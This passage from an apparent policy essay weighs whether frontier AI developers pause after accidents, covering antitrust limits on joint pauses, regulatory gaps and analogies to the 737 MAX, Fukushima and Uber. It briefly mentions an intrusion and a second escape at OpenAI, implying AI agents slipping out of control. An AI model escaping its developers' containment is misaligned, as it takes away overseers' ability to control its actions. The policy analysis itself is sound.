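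Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding. None of the deadlines requires a company to stop anything after a warning. An auditor could still make stopping easier if its findings reassured one company that the others were being careful too, but the audited companies would have to let the auditor share those findings.

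OpenAI still lacked that reassurance in November, when it said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). OpenAI's own proposal would do little to help in its present form. Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

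American competition law is another obstacle to a joint pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering their reasons. A company that pauses alone faces little legal risk because it has made no agreement. But a joint pause needs commitments, checks and consequences for cheating, and a court would treat these as evidence of an illegal agreement.

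Safety might not be a defence, either. An American engineers' association once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is much greater, but a company's lawyers may not want to go through years of litigation to find out. If Congress required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, the problem would largely disappear, because they would be obeying a law rather than conspiring with each other.

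Congress had not acted by December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, reports that eleven weeks passed between Amodei's two essays with no new laws and no real enforcement. In September, David Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying their appeals would otherwise look like an attempt to write rules that suited them. After Anthropic announced its delay, he still called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules more easily than small ones.

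Alarm had not obviously faded by then. In 2023 an open letter calling for a six-month pause attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. Two developers paused in 2026, and the longest stop began four months after the intrusion. However, Anthropic said no incident had caused that stop, and the models of 2026 were far more capable than those of 2023. New incidents also kept occurring, including a second escape at OpenAI in September, so the events of that autumn don't show how long the effect of a single failure lasts.

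### The Boeing 737 MAX, Fukushima and Uber's test car

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that alarm over a failure can lead almost everyone to stop. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the model the next day, and Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. The American regulator said that day that it had no basis for a grounding, but ordered one on 13 March. It cited new evidence from the crash site and satellite data, though being almost the last to act probably added to the pressure.

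Airlines could no longer gain by flying the plane while their rivals kept it on the ground. The American order lasted 20 months, long after the first shock, because it stayed in force until the regulator approved Boeing's changes. The grounding did not affect manufacturers equally, though. Boeing's deliveries of commercial aircraft fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019, while its rival Airbus's rose from 800 to 863.

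Regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash. The first, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people, and airlines kept flying the model for more than four months afterwards. Regulators could act quickly after the second crash because they already had the power to ground a plane. No American agency has a comparable, clearly established power over an AI model running inside a developer's own data centre.

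Countries reacted differently to the Fukushima accident of 11 March 2011. Germany returned to its plan to give up nuclear power. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident and none running by May 2012, although it later restarted some. In June 2011, about 94% of Italian voters rejected a return to nuclear power. China suspended approvals of new plants within a week, then resumed them in October 2012 and built dozens of reactors. The United States approved two new reactors in Georgia in February 2012.

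These governments had all seen the same accident, but Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement, while China needed much more electricity. Alarm therefore seems to have had the most lasting effect where opposition was already strong, and in that situation cautious actors can end up stopping alone.

The first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving test car is a closer parallel to AI. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended its tests in every city, and eight days after the crash Arizona's governor barred it from testing in the state. Toyota and Nvidia also paused their tests on public roads, but Waymo and Cruise continued.

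Waymo's chief executive said within a week that he was confident its cars could have handled the situation. On 27 March, Waymo announced plans to buy up to 20,000 electric cars from Jaguar. In December, Waymo started a paid service near Phoenix and Uber resumed limited testing in Pittsburgh. Uber gave up its self-driving unit two years later.

But Waymo wasn't necessarily careless. Investigators found serious weaknesses in Uber's safety practices, and Uber's safety driver had been looking at her phone. If the fault was Uber's alone, a rival with better cars had less reason to stop. Whether the rivals ignored a warning therefore depends on whether they shared the flaw.

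### Whether one firm's failure helps its rivals

Research on other industries shows that a firm's failure can hurt or help its rivals. In *Contagion and Competitive Intra-Industry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (1992), Larry Lang and René Stulz studied 59 large bankruptcies. On average, a bankruptcy announcement reduced the value of the firm's competitors by about 1%, presumably because investors learned something bad about the whole industry. But in concentrated industries whose firms had little debt, competitors gained, since they could take over the bankrupt firm's customers.

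In *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (2012), Seth Freedman, Melissa Kearney and Mara Lederman studied how customers responded after American companies recalled many toys in 2007, often because of lead paint. That Christmas, sales of the types of toys involved fell more than sales of other toys, and manufacturers that had recalled nothing also lost sales. The researchers found no sign that customers avoided unrelated types of toys from the companies with recalls.

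Parents seem to have drawn conclusions about a type of toy rather than a company. If customers treat AI agents the same way, one developer's accident would hurt every company that sells agents, so rivals would have a reason to want strict standards for all of them. If customers blame the developer instead, its few large rivals stand to gain. Frontier AI is a concentrated industry, so Lang and Stulz's results suggest that rivals could well benefit, although a bankruptcy removes a competitor and an accident usually doesn't.

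### What to watch after an accident

An analyst should look first for a rule that binds every developer and names someone who can enforce it. Companies' lobbying shows whether they want such a rule. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, pointed out in September that OpenAI had tried in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, according to Axios. OpenAI's calls for shared limits will be more convincing if it supports specific bills that would cover it.

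How long a change lasts matters more than how quickly it came. Amodei said Anthropic would extend its delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. He also recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* says he may lengthen it. Whether Anthropic lengthens the wait or quietly drops it over the next year would show how much of the alarm has lasted.

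Finally, an analyst should check whether the least cautious developers changed, because for some dangers they determine the outcome for everyone. That means looking at Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers before Anthropic. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. If the next serious accident happens at an American company, Chinese developers may again treat it as someone else's mistake, unless they find the same flaw in their own agents.
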